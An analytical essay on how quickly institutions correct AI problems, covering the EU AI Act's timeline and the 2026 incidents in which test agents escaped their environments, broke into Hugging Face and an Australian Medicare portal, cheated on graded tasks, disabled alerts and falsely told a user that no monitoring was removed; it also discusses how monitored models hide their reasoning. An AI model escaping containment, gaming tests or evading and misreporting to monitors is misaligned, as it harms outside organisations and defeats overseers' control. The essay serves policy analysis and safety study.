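As AI does more of the work, resignations may hurt a company less. In April 2025 Google's chief executive said that AI generated well over 30 per cent of the company's new code, and AI developers have since reported much higher shares for their own code. These are companies' own counts, and they don't measure employees' leverage. Suppose a laboratory has a thousand researchers and 300 resign. If AI does half of the work independently, output falls by 15 per cent, and if AI does nine tenths, it falls by 3 per cent. But if a person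 still has to decide what to try next and whether to believe each result, output falls by 30 per cent however much AI contributes. The share of the work that could continue for a month without staff would show how much leverage they still have, but no company publishes it.

Employees who expect that share to grow have a reason to trade their leverage soon for rights that don't depend on being hard to replace. Workers and soldiers did this when they won the vote. California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models already protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It protects them even if they are easy to replace, but it helps less in a company where few people are left to see what its systems are doing.

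## The European Union's AI Act as a slow feedback loop

Workers who trade their leverage for legal rights need laws that keep up with what they regulate. The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026.

The Act has all the parts of a feedback loop. Its goals are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to support innovation, but it sets no numerical targets for them, so officials cannot check results against a figure like New Zealand's inflation target of 0 to 2 per cent. Its sensors are companies' own reports, complaints from the public and tests by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Its responses range from written questions to fines and orders to change a model.

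### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The 2021 bill sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or grades exams. A model with no fixed use didn't fit this scheme. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, were still working on the bill. Parliament then asked for duties on the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy feared that this would hold back European developers and wanted companies to regulate themselves. The compromise of December 2023 set light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm across the EU.

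The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. Its duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later. For another year, the AI Office could help companies comply but not penalise them, according to EUbusiness.

| Date | Stage | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
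| 14 June 2023 | Parliament votes for duties on the models behind chatbots | 26 |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree on a compromise | 32 |
| 13 June 2024 | Date of the Act | 38 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission may enforce those duties | 63 |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | 64 |
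| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin (originally 2 August 2026) | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI built into regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) | 87 |

In 2025 the research organisation METR estimated that the length of tasks leading AI systems can complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it doubled five times between the proposal and the date of the Act, and nine times, or about 500-fold, before the Commission could enforce anything against a model's developer. At the four-month rate that testers measured more recently, it would double three times in the year between the start of developers' duties and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. For three doublings, the e^(pτ) limit gives an amplification of at least eight.

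The Act may turn out to be faster than these comparisons suggest, because legislators spent most of the 63 months writing a law where none existed. From now on, its speed will depend on how long it takes to notice that a rule doesn't work and change it.

### The parts meant to speed correction

The Act's drafters expected parts of it to go out of date and left much of the detail to texts that are easier to change. Companies show that they meet their duties mainly through a code of practice, which the AI Office can revise without a vote in Parliament. They may also prove compliance in other ways, under the text that the Council of the EU adopted. The independent experts who wrote the code consulted about a thousand participants and finished on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after their 2 May deadline and three weeks before the duties began. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to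 the European Commission, though Meta refused.

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines for doing so. A company has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious breach of cybersecurity, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. These periods begin only when the company learns that its model was involved. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November 2026 that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall view. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

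A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model that the companies and the Office have missed. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, ten months after the duties began. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel met Virkkunen in a special session on 9 October and contributed questions to the requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

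The Commission can also amend parts of the Act, including the list of high-risk uses, by delegated act. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend this by three more. With drafting and consultation, a change takes at least half a year in practice. The Commission cannot add a banned practice this way, because that requires a new law.

Deutsch would have asked about lead as well as lag. In an FAQ that was online in April 2026, the European Commission wrote that it was monitoring AI agents and would consider strategies for their risks "if need be". By August it was dealing with agents that had broken into other organisations' computers.

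### The 10^25 threshold

The heavier duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities". *Article 51, EU AI Act* presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. A leading AI chip of 2023 performed roughly 10^15 operations per second, so at full speed one chip would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 chips would need about twelve days.

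Legislators chose training computation because it is easy to measure, they had no agreed test of dangerous capabilities, and models trained with more computation had generally been more capable. Companies book their chips long in advance, so they know before training ends whether a model will exceed the threshold. They must tell the AI Office within two weeks of knowing. Early notice matters most for models whose weights a company plans to publish, since nobody can recall published weights.

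The Commission explained in December 2023 that the 10^25 threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Three developments have since weakened it.

- More developers passed it. By the middle of 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI counted over thirty models above the line, so crossing it no longer singled out the most advanced.
- Training became more efficient. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate has held, three years bring 4.5 halvings, and a developer could now match a 10^25 model of December 2023 with about 4.4 × 10^23 operations.
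- Developers found other ways to improve models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gained much of its ability by computing longer before it answers, and that computation doesn't count as training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 on many tests. Epoch's estimate for its training was roughly a third of the threshold.

The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. But the first development is a reason to raise it, and the other two are reasons to lower it. At 10^26, a model like R1 would be even further below the threshold, while at 10^24 the AI Office would have to supervise many models that nobody considers dangerous. A delegated act can change the threshold within a year, but it cannot make computation a good measure of risk again.

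The Act therefore allows exceptions in both directions. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The threshold works like the Cyberstride programs in Chile, as a filter that determines which cases officials look at first. That is a reasonable use of a crude number if there are enough officials to review the cases.

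### The amendment of 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a first round of changes to the Act, and legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says this was because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, the national authorities and the system for certifying products were all late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. They now begin sixteen months later for most systems and twelve months later for those in regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

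The loop arguably worked, in that officials noticed companies would face rules they had no practical way to follow, and lawmakers corrected the schedule in about eight months. But both were responding to the burden on companies. The high-risk duties had never applied, so nobody could have learned whether they protect job applicants or borrowers, and the delay postpones that evidence.

The same amendment dealt with another problem much faster. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X over sexualised images that people had made with its Grok chatbot. By July, legislators had used the amendment to ban AI systems that generate such images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December, just over ten months after the investigation began. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes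 amid gender violence pushback* (2026) adds that the Commission was still collecting comments on its guidelines for the ban, until 8 January 2027.

After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers also took only about a year to agree on rules for general-purpose models. In both cases they could add to a bill already under discussion. If a problem appears when no bill is open, lawmakers have to wait for the Commission to propose one.

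### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order companies to reduce a risk, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). According to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, more than thirty companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the first formal requests for information. The AI Office sent them on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

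The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, or about one for each of these companies (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

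The summer's break-ins then raised the question of whether the Act covers a model still in testing (Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)). Some lawyers say it covers only models on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If courts reject this reading, the Commission will have no way to respond to a kind of disturbance that has already occurred.

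In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

AI Act proceedings could take years, judging by a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened the case against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only in December 2026 (The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*). An AI case that began in January 2027 and moved at the same pace would reach preliminary findings in September 2029. By December 2026, the Commission had fined three companies under the Digital Services Act, and it says its decisions have to stand up in court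 (inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*).

However, companies sometimes change their conduct long before a ruling. Meta made concessions in another case, and the Commission closed it. The AI Office also prefers to start with technical talks with developers, which it has held since 2025. A company might fix a fault within weeks of such a talk, but outsiders cannot tell how often this happens because the talks are private.

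### Does slow law matter?

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred experts, describes AI capabilities growing faster than the evidence about their risks. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Most measures against the risks were still voluntary. The problems with testing are evidence that the sensors are poor as well as slow, so even if the EU could amend the AI Act overnight, the law would still depend on unreliable tests.

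Shaoshan Liu thinks delay itself is the main danger, at least for robots that run on general AI models. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes three delays, in noticing an effect, in institutions' response, and in help reaching the people affected. If robots take over moving goods in a warehouse while the staff keep packing, employment statistics show no change, though the work and its pay may already be different. The Act doesn't require anyone to report such shifts. Liu admits there is little data on how widely companies use these robots, so the argument is about what could happen.

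Liu also proposes measuring response time up to the point when an authority changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or delivers material support. Making a statement or beginning a consultation does not count. By this measure, the response to the Grok images came in January 2026, with the investigation of X, although the ban took effect more than ten months later. A formal review can begin long before anything changes for the people harmed, so it would be better to record both the date of the first qualifying action and the date the change takes effect.

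Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* supports the opposite view, that slow lawmaking may be acceptable because AI spreads slowly through society. They note that American factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but a study they cite estimated that they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If hospitals and banks adopt AI only as fast as they can reorganise, sixteen more months without high-risk duties may do limited harm.

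That argument is strongest for uses that thousands of organisations adopt one by one. It is weaker where one organisation decides for everybody, as when the Australian welfare department sent hundreds of thousands of people debt notices based on averaged income. It hardly applies to an agent that breaks out of a developer's test environment, because the harm occurs before anyone adopts the product. This suggests the EU had better reasons to postpone the high-risk duties than to postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which it left in place.

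In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich argue that legislators have more than one chance to get AI right. They recall that when steam trains were new, officials worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. They want regulators to collect evidence throughout a rule's life, revise the rule, and improve how they learn. They concede that this is hard, because agreeing on a rule takes so much effort that institutions prefer to leave it unchanged.

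Rules that change easily also give lobbyists more opportunities. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser mention reports that the Trump administration had pressed the EU to loosen the Act, and regulators who face both pressure and evidence may find it hard to say which one changed their decision. Legislators could guard against this by stating in advance what evidence would justify a change. If the 2024 Act had set the high-risk duties to begin a fixed time after the standards were ready, the delay would have followed from a published condition instead of negotiations in the final months.

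Victor Frimpong doubts that more rules bring more control, however fast they come. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, proposes that regulation can make an organisation look better governed while it loses actual control of its AI systems. He names four mechanisms:

1. Authority fragments. In a bank that lends with the help of AI, engineers, lawyers, compliance staff and managers each hold a part of the decision.
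2. Companies set up committees and principles for show, with no power to stop a system.
3. Control moves to outside suppliers, though the bank still answers for the results.
4. With so many people involved, nobody feels able to act.

Laws that regulate procedures rather than outcomes, which Teubner called reflexive, seem the most exposed to this. But Frimpong has no data and calls his propositions exploratory. The second and third mechanisms can also operate without regulation, because buying AI is cheaper than building it and companies like to appear responsible. He does not compare regulated companies with unregulated ones.

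The postponement of the high-risk duties makes such a comparison possible. Researchers could stage a fault in the lending software of several European banks before December 2027, measure how long each bank takes to switch it off, and repeat the exercise a year after the duties begin. They would need banks outside the EU as a control group, because the software will also change in the meantime. If the European banks became slower and the others did not, that would be the first real evidence for Frimpong's claim.

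## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and how fast they were corrected

In the summer of 2026, AI developers went through an unplanned version of such an exercise when agents they were training or testing broke into other organisations' computers. Several dated accounts now show how long people took to notice, to tell those affected and to stop the agents.

### From break-in to correction

The most serious case began when OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents away from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both barriers, left messages for one another and searched for the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform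 where developers share AI models and data. METR investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) adds METR's caveats that the logs were incomplete and that the investigators used AI agents to help read them.

Three weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Its task was to research medical spending, and it took unpublished figures. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from them.

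Two later cases stayed largely inside OpenAI. On 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot it should not have been able to reach. The timing comes from California's lawsuit, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and no court has tested it. In early October two agents that were writing code for OpenAI staff disabled parts of the system that monitors agents. The dates come from Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026).

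The numbers in brackets are days since the start of each incident.

| Incident | Start | Who noticed | When outsiders learned of it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August (54) | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September (83) | The agency was securing the portal by 14 September (87) |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July (2); OpenAI, on 20 July (9) | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July (5), OpenAI on 21 July (10) | OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July (9) and shut down the last related model on 29 July (18) |
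| Agent contacts a chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI, within minutes (0) | OpenAI reported it by 25 September (5) | OpenAI stopped the run after about two hours (0) |
| Two agents disable monitoring | 3 and 6 October | OpenAI, the same day (0) | OpenAI reported both on 20 October (17 and 14) | OpenAI had added an automatic stop by 20 October (17 and 14) |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the first incident, nine to trace the second to its own agents, and less than a day to notice the others. Some of this improvement is probably real, because the company extended its monitoring after July. But recent incidents will always seem to have been detected quickly, since a September incident that nobody finds until the spring of 2027 cannot be in the table yet. Such delays have already happened. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI rated two of the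 four incidents it disclosed in mid-October critical, and had neither found nor disclosed those two for months.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had evidence of trouble well before 11 July. According to its technical report of 26 August, the agents first messaged one another in May, and late that month an internal team saw both the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the test and advised that the test could continue. A second alarm came on 5 July, after the agents had knocked out an internal software service by overloading it. Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and resumed testing on 7 July with new protections, but agents were on the internet again a day later.

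The June alarm came 14 days before the attack, but OpenAI did not block the test until 23 days after the alarm.

The sensors worked on both occasions, but staff misinterpreted what they detected. They treated the events as a software fault and restored the software, so their feedback loop kept a service running while nobody corrected the agents' behaviour. The leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the agents' messages or did not grasp what they meant. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the attack itself mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways their developers had not intended.

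The agents were in a feedback loop too, with a goal that many of them could not reach. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198. Agents that rarely gave up tried riskier and riskier methods, much as a speed controller on a hill keeps adding up its shortfall in speed. Most of them already had the right answer through cheating, but carried on because they had read that the grading software would also check how they found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. Training had made this worse by rewarding some earlier cheating, creating an amplifying loop in which cheating became more common. OpenAI is now expanding its use of rewards for models that report a broken task or stop safely, which gives the loop a way to end.

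### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and cut off the intruder on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who cites the company's timeline. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, though it did not know whose (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

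OpenAI discovered its link to the Hugging Face break-in by accident. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI's staff to strange activity in the company's own research network. While investigating, they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had left behind and contacted Hugging Face, whose staff replied that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in their own investigation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges instead that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. OpenAI's chronology is more detailed and more convincing on the order of events, but it also shows that OpenAI relied on the victim's evidence to confirm the link.

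In the Medicare case, Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice the break-in. OpenAI found it during a review of billions of past agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI logged the case by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia for another 29 days. It sent the email to an address meant for public tips, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without its message.

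OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The company now promises to notify those affected immediately and is checking its agents' activity back to November 2025.

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). On 16 September, the company disclosed six more incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

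By mid-November the company had made 27 cases public, only about a third of the more than 80 that California says it admitted to. These were losses of control during testing, and most may not have been successful attacks.

Outside evaluators and governments were not the first to notice any of these cases. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents that hacked Hugging Face only after the attack, at OpenAI's invitation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public incident monitor whose entry for the attack is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI announced it (OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026)).

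Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, a delay of three months or more for the earliest. It disclosed a fourth case in September. The Meta agent whose unrequested advice had exposed internal systems in March was helping employees at the time, not being tested. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. That may be true, but outsiders can compare how quickly the laboratories notice such incidents only if each publishes the same dates.

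### Responses by companies and states

| Response | Does it bind? | Who can lift it? | Did it change behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | No | OpenAI | Yes, training stopped |
| Anthropic's halt to outside cyber tests and some training | No | Anthropic | Yes, for several weeks |
| Cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | OpenAI | Yes |
| Pledges to admit embedded evaluators | No | Each company | No evidence yet |
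| White House accord | No | Each signatory | No evidence yet |
| State reporting laws | Yes | State legislatures | Unclear |
| California's lawsuit | Only if a court rules | The court | Not yet |
| US–China channel | No | Either government | No evidence yet |

Companies acted fastest. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After the incident of 20 September, it announced a much wider pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Two weeks later the agents that disabled monitoring were working inside the company, one of them running on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, so the pause had either ended or had exceptions for everyday work.

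OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. It withheld the model because it had reportedly shown more deception in internal tests than its predecessors, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but he did not think the industry as a whole needed to slow down.

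On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside an AI company while it develops its models. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. An embedded evaluator might have helped on 27 June, when the people who saw the alarm were also responsible for keeping the research infrastructure running. Like Beer's algedonic signal, an evaluator's warning could bypass the managers in between. But this depends on whether evaluators see alarms as they happen and whether they may publish their findings if the company objects. The company would also give up little control if it could dismiss its evaluators.

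The White House accord of 29 September has the most prominent signatories. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Four days earlier, the United States had announced regular talks with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each government can report only what it knows about its own companies, and the American government learned of the Hugging Face attack after the victim did.

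Investigations carry more force. The EU sent its formal requests in August, and by the end of September the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices in the United States, was looking into several AI companies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went furthest and sued OpenAI on 16 November. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that his office had also been examining Anthropic. His suit relies on state rules against public nuisance and unfair competition that apply to any business.

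The penalties Bonta seeks are small. At $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI $400,000 if the court counted each incident once. The court orders he seeks matter more. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. If he wins, OpenAI will for the first time face a limit on its testing that it cannot lift itself.

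California's 2025 law requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, and New York's law on advanced AI models takes effect in January 2027. Yet Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted letters, which suggests that reporting has not fully informed the state. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with his office. Australia has set up a task force, is considering compulsory reporting of breaches, and plans an AI safety law for 2027. Kwon said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting.

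### AI systems that monitor AI systems

The review that found the Medicare case covered billions of runs. If a person needed one minute per run, a single billion would take more than 9,000 people a full working year. No company could hire enough people to do this, and OpenAI uses AI models as monitors instead. In chain-of-thought monitoring, one model reads the reasoning that another model writes out before it acts, and alerts staff to anything suspicious. This gives human overseers more variety in Ashby's sense, because they can respond differently to runs they would otherwise never have seen.

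OpenAI had such monitors before July but did not run them on the test that led to the attack. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents were often explicit about what they were doing, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. A better test is whether the monitors catch new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI now requires them for all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, can use tools.

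Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes stopping the default, whereas in June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. But on 20 September, according to California, OpenAI noticed the problem within minutes and the run continued for about two more hours. Either the alert did not count as one of the most severe, or the staff missed their deadline. Both October cases also fell below the top level of severity, so nothing stopped automatically. OpenAI wants shutdown to become fully automatic in severe cases, much like trading halts on stock exchanges.

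Thresholds for such shutdowns are hard to set because dangerous runs are rare. Suppose a monitor reads a million runs a day and ten of them are dangerous. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, staff receive about a thousand false alarms a day, or a hundred for every real one. If each alarm stops the work, research makes little progress. If staff come to expect false alarms, they will respond as they did on 27 June.

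The reasoning that monitors read may also be misleading. In 2025 OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker found that a monitor reading a model's reasoning could catch it cheating. When they penalised the model for suspicious reasoning during training, it learned to leave its intentions out and kept cheating. The same year, Anthropic researchers gave several models questions that included hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of cases. California's complaint also cites a November 2026 OpenAI study, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

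In the October cases, the monitored agents could interfere with the monitor, a problem that no improvement in reading would solve. To prevent leaks, a researcher had told one agent not to send any messages, and it applied this instruction to the monitor's alerts as well. The monitor kept running and recording, but nobody received its warnings. The second agent deleted monitoring code while moving a program, then told its user that it had not removed any active monitoring. OpenAI has not concluded that either agent meant to escape oversight, and it has no full explanation. Its automatic reviewer can now detect and stop such actions. A regulator is of little use if the system it regulates can disable it, and for Ashby this is a question of who may act on the regulator.

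Corrections can also cause new disturbances. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The company suspected, but was not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*).

In December OpenAI described how it combines fixed tests, monitoring of working agents and AI auditors that search for hidden faults, because each method misses some problems. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that models can recognise a fixed test and behave better during it, while auditors may find a fault without showing how often it occurs in practice. Using several methods is sensible, but OpenAI chooses and runs all three, so none is an independent check.

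### Did the loops work?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and the record since then can be read as a feedback loop that worked. People found the harm, stopped the test within ten days, halted training within weeks and gave up a product launch. Australia's Robodebt scheme, by comparison, ran for more than four years. Nobody has reported any loss to patients or customers, and OpenAI now notices some kinds of misbehaviour within minutes.

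*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta called the same attack "entirely foreseeable" and said the warnings had come earlier. One can then read the record as showing that the feedback loops worked only because developers chose to act. No government ordered any of the pauses, and each time a developer decided what counted as an incident, whom to tell and when to start again. The commentator TheZvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, gives OpenAI some credit for quickly admitting its part but points out that Hugging Face had already gone to the authorities.

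The second reading is closer to the truth, although outsiders influenced what the developers chose. Hugging Face's announcement meant that someone would keep looking for the culprit. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia four weeks after logging the break-in and about a week after the Reuters report on the German forum. The publicity may have hurried the company, or the company may have been working through a long list, since it told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than a hundred organisations. Employees had also asked for a slower pace in their open letter that July.

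In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents had also taken control of part of the company's own research network, and an alarm about that network led to the discovery of the break-in. Stopping the agents therefore protected OpenAI as well as Hugging Face. The Medicare break-in harmed only an outsider, and OpenAI took 29 days to disclose it after finding it. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a developer's own feedback loop works fastest when the developer is among those at risk.

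Outsiders have had less influence over restarting than over any other step. In September OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 7 July its staff had restarted the tests with new protections, and the agents got past those protections in one day.
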